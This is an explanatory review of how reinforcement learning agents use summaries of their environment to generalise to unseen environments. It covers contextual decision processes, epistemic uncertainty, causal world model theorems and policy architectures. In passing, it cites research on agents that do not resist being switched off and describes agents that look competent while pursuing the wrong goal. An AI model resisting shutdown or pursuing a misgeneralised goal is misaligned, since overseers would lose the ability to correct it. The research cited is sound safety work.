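# Reinforcement learning agents that act from a summary of their environment, and how they generalise to new environments

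## What is an environment summary, and what counts as an unseen environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The agent's environment consists of the states it can encounter, the actions it can take, the results of those actions, and the rewards. For a long time, researchers mostly tested agents in the same environment they had trained them in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such agents perform badly when the environment changes even slightly.

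An environment summary is information about how an environment works that the agent receives separately from its moment-to-moment observations. Examples include the friction of the floor under a robot, the rules of a board game, and the list of tools that a language model may call. The hope is that an agent that has learned to use summaries in many environments can use the summary of a new one to act well there from the start.

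### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose an agent stands on an empty grid of squares, one of which is the goal. Its state is the square it occupies, and its actions are a step up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on what it observes, and is usually a neural network. We write π(s) for the action the agent picks in state s under this policy.

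The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less: G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a route that reaches the goal in three steps has a return of 0.81, and one that takes five steps has a return of about 0.66. Training adjusts the network towards choices that bring a higher return, so here it favours the shorter route.

A complete specification of this sort is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, a rule for where the agent starts, and the dynamics, which determine how the state changes in response to an action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

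### A family of environments

Rewards can change while dynamics stay the same. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a goal that moves from the agent's right to its left. Steps to the right now take the agent further from its reward instead of closer, but every step still moves it across the grid as before. The reverse can also happen. If the floor turns to ice, the goal stays in the same place, but the agent's steps no longer take it where they used to.

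The standard way to describe such a family is the contextual Markov decision process, defined by Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. All environments in the family share a set of states S and a set of actions A. Each value of a variable c, called the context, specifies one environment, which is an ordinary decision process with its own dynamics P_c, rewards R_c and distribution of starting states ρ_c. Hallak and colleagues had websites in mind, where a visitor's age, location and device affect how that visitor responds to a page. These do not change during the visit, and the site may not know them.

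One could instead treat the context as part of the state. Hallak and colleagues thought this wasteful, because no action leads from a state with one context to a state with another, so the enlarged process splits into disconnected parts. Kirk and colleagues do include the context c in the state, and require that it never change within an episode (one run from start to finish). Their version usefully shows what happens when the agent cannot see c. Part of the state is then hidden, so a family of fully visible environments becomes, to the agent, a single partly hidden one.

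Requiring the context to stay fixed is a simplification. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that context should also include slowly changing quantities, including some that the agent affects, such as the charge left in a robot's battery.

### Acting with and without the context

A context-blind policy, π(s), trains across the whole family of environments with no input identifying the current one. A context-aware policy, π(s, c), also receives the context or a summary of it. Biedenkapp gives a toy case in which the best action depends on the context. There is one state, and the context c and action a are each 0 or 1. The reward is their exclusive-or, r = a ⊕ c, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

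If both contexts are equally likely and the blind policy chooses action 1 with probability p, it earns p on average in context 0 and 1 − p in context 1. Its overall average is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 for any p, so training cannot improve it. A context-aware policy chooses a = 1 − c and scores 1 every time. If context 0 came up nine times in ten, a blind policy could average 0.9 by always choosing action 1, but it would be wrong every time context 1 came up.

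Few real problems are this extreme. According to Benjamins and colleagues, a blind policy can be optimal in two contexts unless the agent can reach, in both, a state where the best action differs between them. If there is such a state, only a policy that takes c as an input can be optimal in both contexts. However, a blind policy may avoid this problem if its observations reveal the context, as when a camera shows that the floor is icy.

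Domain randomisation means training an agent in randomly varied environments, usually simulated ones, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomised simulated images to train a detector that located real objects to within 1.5 cm. Policies trained like this are typically context-blind, and Biedenkapp notes that they learn behaviour that works well on average but is often suboptimal in any particular environment.

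### Kinds of summary

The simplest summary is a short list of physical quantities. Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a library of test environments in which the experimenter can set features such as gravity, friction, joint stiffness and the mass of a robot's torso. The experimenter can also choose whether to show these features to the agent. Of CARL's 145 features, 99% affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. The easiest way to use these values is to append them to the observation.

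However, a context is not always a useful summary. Procgen, a suite of video games for testing agents, generates each level from a random seed. The seed is formally the context because it determines everything about the level, but a player told only the seed would not know where the walls are.

Written descriptions can contain far more information than a few numbers, and they can be more or less complete. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives a language model four levels of description of one gridworld and compares how they affect its task of working out how the gridworld behaves. The first level has no description, and the second gives only the size of the grid. The third adds the boundary walls, a goal in a corner and a start in the interior. The fourth adds that there are no obstacles and that the start and the goal corner vary between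 episodes. A game manual is a longer text of the same kind, and an agent has to learn how its sentences relate to what it observes.

Explanations of games in ordinary language tend to be ambiguous and incomplete. A game description language avoids much of this by stating the rules in a formal notation that a compiler can turn into a playable simulator. Ludii, one such system, has a library of more than 1,400 games. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024), in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, propose giving agents such descriptions as context, and suspect that unrestricted generalisation to new environments will require descriptions this complete. They compare the agent to a person who cannot play an unfamiliar board game well until someone explains the rules. But a reader must know the notation to understand even a complete description. For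 example, Ludii's description of noughts and crosses omits the rule that players take turns, because turn-taking is the default.

When no summary is supplied, the agent has to produce its own. Typically, a second network compresses the agent's recent observations and actions into an embedding, a vector of numbers that stands in for the missing context. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) reviews several such estimators for robots whose physical parameters are known only in simulation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) describes a common two-phase method in which an expert policy first trains with the true context, and a second network then learns to reproduce the expert's encoding of that context from history alone. *Learning to Decide with Just Enough* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compress past interactions and outside signals into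 a short summary that is added to the agent's state. These cases fit the definition only loosely, since the information comes from the agent's own observations, but we include them because the policy receives the result as a separate input and uses it in the same way as a summary from outside.

For a language-model agent, which acts in steps by writing commands or tool calls and reading the results, the summary is its prompt together with the descriptions of its tools. *Agent-World* (2026), for example, specifies each environment as a database plus a set of tools that query or modify it. Researchers have not settled how to represent the prompt formally. *Agent-World* counts system prompts among the agent's observations. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) places the prompt and the tool catalogue in the state, along with the earlier turns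 of the conversation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), whose subject is a world model (a learned predictor of what an environment will do next), writes the system prompt as a separate variable c, which is closest to the usage here. The choice matters in practice because an experimenter who treats the prompt as a separate variable will think to change it while holding everything else fixed, which is the obvious way to test whether the agent uses it.

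### Describing an environment and stating a goal

Soemers and colleagues point out that many agents that receive language get only short instructions or hints, which do not fully describe the environment. For example, "Fetch the red cup" specifies a task but not how the gripper works or whether the floor is wet. A list of physical parameters, by contrast, describes physical properties of the environment but not the task.

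Rewards are part of the environment, so a goal is formally part of the context, and the letter c can stand for a goal or for other features of the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), c is the task that a robot has to perform. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), c changes only the dynamics, and the reward function is the same everywhere. Both papers study policies of the form π(s, c), but success in one setting is poor evidence of success in the other. An agent that follows new instructions in a familiar kitchen may still fail with a heavier pan. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) makes the goal explicit as a named input to the language model, alongside the observation.

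### What "unseen" can mean

An unseen environment is one that was absent from training, but it may differ from the training environments a little or a lot. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five things that can change: the starting states, how states produce observations, how the policy's choices become executed actions, the dynamics, and the rewards. In the benchmarks and gridworld experiments they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which of these had changed, and no method ranked first under every kind of change. They conclude that anyone claiming a method is robust should say which kind of change it is robust to.

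Unseen environments also vary in how much they differ from the training environments. The smallest difference is a new example of the same type. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in 976 small gridworlds and tested them in 200 others, as part of work on AI systems that do not resist being switched off. No test layout was a rotation or reflection of a training layout, but the rules were the same throughout. The agents also had a modest summary of their environment, since each saw the map from the start of the episode alongside the current map.

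New combinations of known features are harder to generalise to. For example, a delivery robot might train on dry floors with light and heavy loads, but on wet floors with light loads only. It has then encountered heavy loads and wet floors, but never together. Kirk and colleagues call generalising to such a case combinatorial interpolation. It tests whether the agent has learned the effects of the two features separately enough to combine them.

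Values outside the training range are different because the agent has never encountered anything like them on that feature. For example, a robot trained with loads of 1 to 5 kg might have to carry 8 kg. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) tests agents in contexts beyond the training range. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* measures performance inside and outside the range separately, so good results on the easier cases don't hide failures on the others.

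The most demanding grade is a new interface or new rules. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models in one of five environments (the "held-in" environment) and tested them in the other four (the "held-out" environments). The five included a shopping website, a household simulation and a crafting game, so background knowledge, the form of the observations and the available commands can all change at once. The contextual Markov decision process does not strictly cover this case, because its members share their states and actions. The definition can be extended by counting every possible string of text as an action, but it then no longer guarantees that two environments have anything useful in common.

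These grades describe how an environment is new, but they don't always match how difficult it is for the agent. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a pendulum, then varied one setting at a time from a tenth of its usual value to more than double. Changing the range of starting angles had almost no effect on performance, but changing gravity or the pendulum's length made it much worse.

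### Zero-shot testing and the generalisation gap

A zero-shot test puts the agent in a new environment with no further training there, so the network's weights don't change. The agent may still use its memory of the current episode and read a summary, because these change only the policy's inputs.

Researchers usually measure how much performance an agent loses in unseen environments by the generalisation gap, which is its average return in the training environments minus its average return in unseen ones. A policy that averages 90 points in training environments and 60 in unseen ones has a gap of 30. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a typical case in simulated control tasks, where a standard algorithm's training returns rose steadily while its returns in environments with altered mass, friction or gravity stayed lower.

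A small gap does not by itself show that an agent generalises well. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly everywhere, and an easy set of test environments can make a poor policy look general. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods mainly by their performance in the test environments, with the gap as a secondary figure.

Neither number shows how well an agent could have done. To measure this, Benjamins and colleagues use the optimality gap, the average difference between the best possible return in each context and the return that the policy obtains. When the best possible return is unknown, they estimate it by training a separate specialist for each context. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) makes a similar comparison with racing drones. Its generalist flew a broad range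 of unseen tracks, but on human-designed courses it was 14.52% slower than specialists trained on each course. One specialist, however, crashed on an unfamiliar track after turning right, because the first turn on its training track had been to the right.

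## Why do agents fail in new environments, and how much can a summary help?

An agent can master all its training environments and still act badly in a new one. Sometimes it lacks a skill the new environment requires, such as a manoeuvre it never practised. It can also lack information, because its training is consistent with several accounts of how the new environment works and it has to act before it knows which is right. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this lack of information changes what makes a policy good.

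### A new environment is partly hidden

A partly hidden decision process, such as a family of environments whose context the agent cannot see, is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Ghosh and colleagues argue that a single new environment is in effect a POMDP too, even when its state is fully visible.

Suppose a robot has learned to leave 20 buildings and now stands in a new one, facing two doors. Its camera shows the whole room, but not which door leads out. In the training buildings, the exit was always the wider door and always the one nearer the window. Here the wider door is further from the window, so the robot cannot tell from its experience which door leads out.

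Formally, let M stand for a possible environment and D for everything the agent met in training. Given D, each environment has some probability P(M | D). The best policy is the one with the highest average return under these probabilities:

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π),

where the sum runs over the possible environments and J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment M. A POMDP in which chance picks M at the start of each episode, and hides it from the agent, has exactly the same objective. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" means that the uncertainty lies in the agent's knowledge. The new building has only one exit, and it does not move. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) contrasts this with meta-reinforcement learning, where the environments really do vary according to a distribution fixed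 in advance.

An image classifier is also uncertain about new pictures, but this matters less because it gives only one answer per picture. If a picture is 70% likely to show a cat, "cat" is the best answer. An agent acts many times in a row, so a wrong best guess can make it repeat the same mistake for the rest of the episode. In a blog post, Ghosh (2021) therefore describes generalisation in reinforcement learning as harder in theory as well as in practice.

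### The two-door example

The exit is door A with probability 0.7 and door B with probability 0.3. If the robot tries the wrong door, it uses up one try and stays where it was, and the room looks the same as before. The robot's goal is to get out in as few tries as possible.

A policy that always tries door A is the one most likely to be optimal. With this policy, the robot gets out on the first try in 70% of buildings but never gets out of the other 30%, so the average number of tries is infinite. The average would still be infinite if A were the right door in 99.9% of buildings, because the robot would get stuck in one building in a thousand. Choosing a door by coin toss before each try takes two tries on average, whichever door is right. Ghosh and colleagues prove more general results about how policies that are optimal in training can fail.

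A policy without memory can do a little better than the coin. If it picks A with probability q each time, it needs 1/q tries on average when A is the exit and 1/(1 − q) when B is. Its overall average is

0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q).

The average number of tries is lowest when the robot picks each door in proportion to the square root of its probability, a rule that Ghosh and colleagues derive in an appendix. Here the robot picks A about 60% of the time and needs an average of (√0.7 + √0.3)² ≈ 1.92 tries. Hedging like this is the best policy for a robot that doesn't know which door is right and can't remember which ones it has tried, though it would be a poor choice for one that knew the right door.

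A robot that remembers its failures tries door A first and then B if necessary, which takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 tries on average. A robot that is told the right door needs one try. So memory saves about 0.6 tries on average, and the summary saves another 0.3.

A summary helps more when there are more possibilities. With ten equally likely doors, the robot needs an average of 10 tries without memory, 5.5 with memory and 1 with a summary. A summary also helps more when mistakes are irreversible. If the wrong door locks behind the robot, memory doesn't help, and only a summary can raise the robot's chance of getting out above 70%.

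Because of the Markov property, an agent that sees the full state and knows the environment's dynamics gains nothing from memory. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that memory becomes useful when the environment is unknown, because past transitions help to identify its dynamics. For example, after one failed try at door A, the room looks the same, but the probability that A is the exit has fallen from 0.7 to zero.

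The value of a summary depends on how uncertain the agent is. If door A is the exit with probability b, a robot with memory tries the likelier door first and needs 1 + min(b, 1 − b) tries on average. Being told which door is the exit therefore saves half a try on average when the doors are equally likely, and nothing when the robot is already certain. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) covers problems of this sort, in which an agent keeps a joint belief about its state and which environment it is in. It proves that the best achievable value over a finite number of steps is a convex, piecewise linear function of that belief. Convexity means that accurate information never makes the best policy worse on average, and piecewise linearity allows standard POMDP planning methods to work.

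Ghosh and colleagues used their analysis to design a method that trains an ensemble of policies. They found that it generalised better than existing methods on the Procgen video games, which is some evidence that the problem occurs outside toy examples.

### When a summary removes the uncertainty

A summary reduces the average number of tries to one only if it is complete and true and if the agent has learned to use it.

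A summary is complete if it contains everything the agent needs to decide how to act. If the agent has to leave a building, the summary should identify the exit and mention a key card if the door needs one, but it can leave out the carpet. An incomplete summary can still help by ruling out some possible environments. The agent then faces a smaller epistemic POMDP, in which it should hedge and learn as before.

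How much harm a false summary does depends on the policy. A robot with no memory that always goes to the door given in the summary never gets out when the summary is wrong, while a robot that remembers which door it tried wastes only one try. If summaries are right 90% of the time, whichever door is the exit, trying the indicated door first and then the other takes 1.1 tries on average. That is better than 1.3, so an imperfect summary is still useful, but a robot that has one should also keep its memory.

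Even a complete and true summary is no use to an agent that cannot interpret it. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot zookeeper with a map that shows everything it needs to know about its zoo. The robot learned to read maps in a limited number of zoos, so it can misread the map of a new one. It still needs to hedge, because it is now uncertain about the meaning of the map rather than the layout of the zoo. Written manuals present the same difficulty, and the game MESSENGER tests whether agents can match the descriptions in a manual to the characters they meet.

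### Why training may not teach an agent to read its summary

If reading the summary never leads to a better action in training, nothing rewards the agent for reading it.

The simplest case is a summary that never changes. Suppose the exit is door A in every training building, so the robot always receives the summary "exit: A". One policy goes to whichever door the summary indicates, and another always goes to door A. They take the same actions and earn the same reward in every training episode, so no amount of training in these buildings can favour one over the other. In a building with the summary "exit: B", the first policy gets out in one try, while the second never gets out. More generally, if the summary has the constant value c₀ in training, then for any policy π(s, c) there is a context-blind policy, π′(s) = π(s, c₀), with the same training return. The network's architecture, its starting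 weights and the details of the learning algorithm determine which of the two it ends up closer to.

A summary can also be redundant even if it varies between training environments. Suppose the exit's location changes between training buildings, but a green light always hangs over it. The robot can learn to follow the light and ignore the summary without losing any reward. If a new building has a green light over a cupboard, a robot that learned this will walk into the cupboard, even though its summary is correct. It may look competent while it pursues the wrong goal.

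Robot policies that take a camera image and a written instruction can have this problem. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction remains once we know the image. *APT* (2026) starts from the inequality

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much the instruction helps to predict the action once the image is known. It cannot exceed the right side, which is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. For example, if each image is followed by one of two instructions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the right side is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if they were equally likely. A policy that ignores the instruction then has a training loss at most about 0.08 bits higher than the best policy that reads it. *LangForce* (2026) makes the same argument and calls the result "information collapse".

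These two papers concern imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy demonstrated actions, so their inequality bounds prediction error and not, directly, reward. It also shows only that ignoring the text adds little to this error. *APT* adds that gradient descent is biased towards the image-only policy because that policy is simpler, which is plausible but does not follow from the inequality.

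*LA4VLA* (2026) measured how a robot's movements changed when the instruction stayed the same but the image that normally went with it was replaced. With a different image of the same scene, opposite instructions no longer produced clearly different movements. With an image associated with the opposite direction, the movements shifted towards that direction. The instructions specified what to do rather than how the environment worked, but the same reasoning about inputs that an agent ignores applies.

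To reward an agent for reading the summary, training has to include situations that look the same to the agent but have different summaries and different best actions. Biedenkapp's exclusive-or example includes such situations. Even then, the agent may not learn what the summaries mean. A robot trained with both "exit: A" and "exit: B" could treat them as arbitrary codes for two routes, which would not help it when the summary is "exit: C".

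### What an agent needs to know besides the summary

A summary usually describes what is different about an environment, and the agent must work out the consequences. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to do this for a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. A change to the environment, σ, is an intervention on these variables, such as fixing one at a value or adding a constant to it. The agent receives σ and chooses a decision d using the policy π(d | observations, σ). Richens and Everitt identify σ with the context variable in Kirk and colleagues' survey, so this is a context-aware policy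 with a true summary of what has changed.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients, so to make good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. An agent that adapts without being told what changed needs at least as much knowledge, because it would do just as well if it were given a summary of the change and ignored it.

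The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions. To illustrate this with the two doors, we now give the robot only one try and tell it that we will leave the building alone with probability p and otherwise move the exit to door B. The exit is then at A with probability 0.7p, so an optimal robot picks A when 0.7p is above 0.5, that is, when p is above about 0.714. Someone who did not know the 0.7 could vary p, see the robot switch doors at 0.714, and calculate 0.5/0.714 = 0.7. Richens and Everitt use mixtures of interventions in this way to recover the whole network of causes upstream of the agent's reward. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that to keep control of the outcome when its causes are disturbed, an agent must know how those causes act, then how the causes of those causes act, and so on.

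Their theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent performs well under every mixture of local interventions, meaning changes to a variable that do not depend on the values of the others. These must cover all the environment's variables, including ones the agent cannot see.
- The best policy depends on how the environment works. Otherwise a fixed policy would do well everywhere.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, only the reward. This fits a classifier or a one-off guess, but it excludes most reinforcement learning.

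Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments, because in some finely balanced ones a variable has no effect on expected reward and so cannot be inferred from the agent's decisions. An optimal agent's policy determines the model exactly. If the agent falls short of optimal by a small amount δ in each environment, its policy determines an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies.

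Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the restriction on the agent's actions. Their theorem covers agents that change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves objects and uses tools.

### New goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem about agents that receive new goals in the same environment. Each goal may require up to n steps, achieved in order. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all of them visible, that its dynamics do not change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same circumstances. Finally, it assumes that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least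 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

From such an agent's choices one can estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a step to the right on an icy floor succeeds with probability P = 0.7. If the agent has δ = 0.1 and handles goals of length 101, the error is at most 0.07. At length 10,001, it is at most 0.007.

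The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as "take this step many times and succeed at most k times" and "take it the same number of times and succeed more than k times". The agent's first action commits it to one of them. As k rises, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first near the number of successes it should expect, so the switching point gives an estimate of the probability of success. The agent doesn't need a separate component that makes predictions, because this information is in its policy.

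This theorem concerns new goals, so it does not show that an agent can cope with new environments. Richens and colleagues argue that new environments require strictly more knowledge than new goals do. Suppose a warning lamp lights up whenever the floor is wet. To pursue goals in this environment, an agent only needs to predict how the lamp and the floor will change together. If someone disconnects the lamp, the agent also has to know that the lamp does not make the floor wet.

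Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good performance on average rather than on every goal. It also shows when an agent must have memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, and a certain outcome has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent that cannot tell the histories apart will predict the outcome correctly only half the time on average, while an agent that can tell them apart could be right 90% of the time. The robot is in this situation before and after its failed try at door A.

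### Agents that fall short of the assumptions

No one has shown that any practical agent performs well under all local interventions or on all goals up to some large length. An agent that does well in a few dozen unseen environments may have learned a causal model, or it may have learned shortcuts that happen to work in all of them, and we cannot tell which from the theorems.

These results also do not show that an agent that falls short has no model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could know a great deal about its environment and still fail because it plans badly. They tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still recover the environment's dynamics from the agents with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.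 Nayebi's theorem helps to explain this, because it requires only good average performance. But the test environment was tiny, and it is unclear how well the procedure would work on a large agent.

Some capable agents need no model of their environment. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the dynamics. Cifuentes makes a similar point about goals that concern only what the agent observes. If all states look the same, an agent can be optimal for these goals without knowing the underlying dynamics.

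An agent that meets the assumptions can also be ignorant of rare events. If a step has a 1% chance of breaking the ice, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of length 101 is only guaranteed to encode that chance to within about 1.5 percentage points, so it could treat the ice as unbreakable. A summary that mentions thin ice could help such an agent a lot, but only if the agent has learned what thin ice does.

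The theorems describe agents that already generalise, but do not show that training will produce such agents. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn which causal structure is right without further assumptions when several fit the training data equally well. Even if an agent does learn a model, the theorems do not show that it uses the model to plan. Nayebi also observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, a robot trained only with exits at door A has not needed to represent what is behind door B, or to learn what "B" means in its summary.

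## How does a policy use a summary made of numbers?

A summary might consist of two numbers, such as the mass of a robot's load and the friction of the floor. The policy network has to combine these numbers, called the context c, with the state s to choose an action. Researchers have tried several designs for this, which differ in how easily training finds a good policy and how well that policy performs when c is outside the training range.

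### Appending the context to the state

The simplest design appends c to s and feeds the longer list into an ordinary network. In CartPole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. With gravity and the pole's length appended, the network has six inputs. Its first layer computes

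h = σ(W_s s + W_c c + b).

Here W_s and W_c are matrices of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because c stays the same throughout an episode, W_c c does too. The context therefore only adds a constant to each unit's input in the first layer, and any more complicated effect has to come from later layers.

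In *MANGA*, Bharadhwaj, Yamaguchi and Maeda (2019) encoded the observations with one network and the physical parameters with another, then joined the two encodings before the layers that choose the action. They wanted the parameters to be on a similar scale to the encoded observations. The context still enters by addition, but a few layers later.

### When visible context helps

Benjamins and colleagues compared agents that had the context appended to their observations with agents that were not given the context. In one test, a simulated walking robot moved through a medium whose viscosity varied from 1 to 2.5 times its usual value. The agents with the context learned faster and more stably, reached a higher final score, and failed in far fewer of the test contexts.

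With a pendulum of varying length, however, the two agents' average performance did not differ meaningfully, and the blind agent was far better at some lengths. In CartPole, visible context helped when the pole's length and the time between decisions varied, but the blind agent did much better when the pole's length and gravity varied. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of length and gravity cancel out. This is plausible, because how fast a pole falls depends roughly on gravity divided by length. Neither kind of agent reliably handled new combinations of familiar values, let alone values outside the training range.

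Biedenkapp notes that appending the context can change which training settings work best, sometimes by a lot, so an agent in these comparisons may do badly because its settings suit the other design.

A theorem helps to explain why blind agents sometimes do so well. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, consider an agent that starts midway between N possible goals, where the context determines which one is real. If the goals are far apart, a blind agent has to visit them in turn. When it takes at least d steps to get from one to the next, its average return is at most

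(1/N) · (1 − γ^(Nd)) / (1 − γ^d)

times that of an agent that goes straight to the right goal. With four goals, d = 50 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is about 55%, and it falls towards 25% as the goals move further apart. But if the goals are areas that overlap, a blind agent can head for the place where they all meet. If this costs at most five extra steps, it keeps at least 95% of the best return, however many goals there are. The theorem also applies to some changes in dynamics. If the context rotates all the agent's movements, for example, the effect is the same as moving the goal.

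Context can speed up training even when a blind policy is good enough. When Beukman and colleagues varied only the pole's length in CartPole, the blind agent eventually did about as well as the others. But it needed more than 600,000 training steps to average 400 points out of 500, while most of the context-aware agents needed fewer than 100,000.

### Why appending can make learning harder

Suppose a cart is at position x relative to its target, with x positive to the right. The command a moves the cart by g·a, where g is 1 if the motor is wired normally and −1 if it is wired backwards. The command that moves the cart to the target is a = −x/g. Both wirings are equally likely, and the distribution of x is symmetric about zero for each wiring.

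Consider first a policy that only adds up its inputs, a = wx + vg + k, where w, v and k are numbers that training can adjust. Since g is 1 or −1, 1/g equals g, and the average squared error is

E[(wx + vg + k + gx)²] = (w² + 1)·E[x²] + v² + k².

The cross terms vanish because x and g are both symmetric about zero. The error is smallest when w, v and k are all zero, so the best policy of this form never moves the cart. This policy has g as an input, but any fixed weight on x that helps with one wiring hurts equally with the other. A policy whose weight on x depends on g, a = w(g)·x, is exactly right when w(g) = −1/g.

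A deep network with g appended can still learn the right answer. If x is always between −1 and 1, the formula a = 1 − |x + g| is exact, and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. So appending g mainly makes the right answer harder to learn. But a solution like this may fail outside the training data. For example, when the motor is wired backwards and x = 2, the formula gives 0 instead of 2.

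If g can take any value in a range, a ReLU network with g appended to its input can only approximate the product, because the network's output is made of flat pieces and the product is a curved surface. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* similarly proves that networks whose weights depend on the context can exactly represent some functions that ReLU networks with the context appended to their input cannot.

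### Generating the policy's weights

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In the basic design, a hypernetwork H turns the context c into weights, θ = H(c), and a policy with those weights turns the state s into an action, a = π(s; θ). In the cart example, H would only have to output −1/g. All contexts share the hypernetwork, so training in one can improve the weights it generates for another.

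The main difficulty is the number of weights. A single layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536, and the hypernetwork has to generate all of them from perhaps two or three numbers.

Researchers have nevertheless used full hypernetworks for physical control. *HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) uses them to generate the weights of both the policy and the network that estimates future reward. The hypernetworks take the state as well as the physical parameters, so the weights can change at every step. The method trains several such policies together and measures uncertainty by how much their estimates disagree. In tests on a chaotic fluid-like system and on steering a particle through a rotating flow, it held up better than other methods when the measurements were noisy or the parameters were wrong. *DCoPilot* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to generate new control policies for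 data centres from numerical specifications, without further training. It handles new specifications by interpolating between those it trained on, so there is little reason to trust it far outside them.

### The Decision Adapter

Beukman and colleagues reduced the number of generated weights by leaving most of the policy fixed. Their design, the Decision Adapter, inserts a small network, the adapter, between two layers of an ordinary policy. It works as follows:

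1. The early layers turn the state into a list of features, x.
2. A hypernetwork turns the context into the adapter's weights, θ = H(c).
3. The adapter computes a correction, A(x; θ), and the policy adds it to the features: x + A(x; θ).
4. The remaining layers turn the corrected features into an action.

For the cart, the early layers could pass x on unchanged and the last layer could multiply by −1. The adapter would then output 0 when the motor is wired normally, giving a command of −x, and −2x when it is wired backwards, giving a command of x.

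The adapter compresses 256 features to 32 and expands them again, which takes about 16,000 weights, a quarter of what a full layer needs. The hypernetwork generates these weights in chunks. In one comparison, this reduced the hypernetwork from about 1.7 million parameters to about 16,000 and slightly improved performance.

Beukman and colleagues compared this design with a blind policy and three other ways to use the context. The first appended the context to the state. The second, cGate, multiplied each feature of the state by a number computed from the context. The third, FLAP, generated only the policy's final layer. All used the same training algorithm and roughly the same number of learnable parameters, and the main results are averages over 16 training runs.

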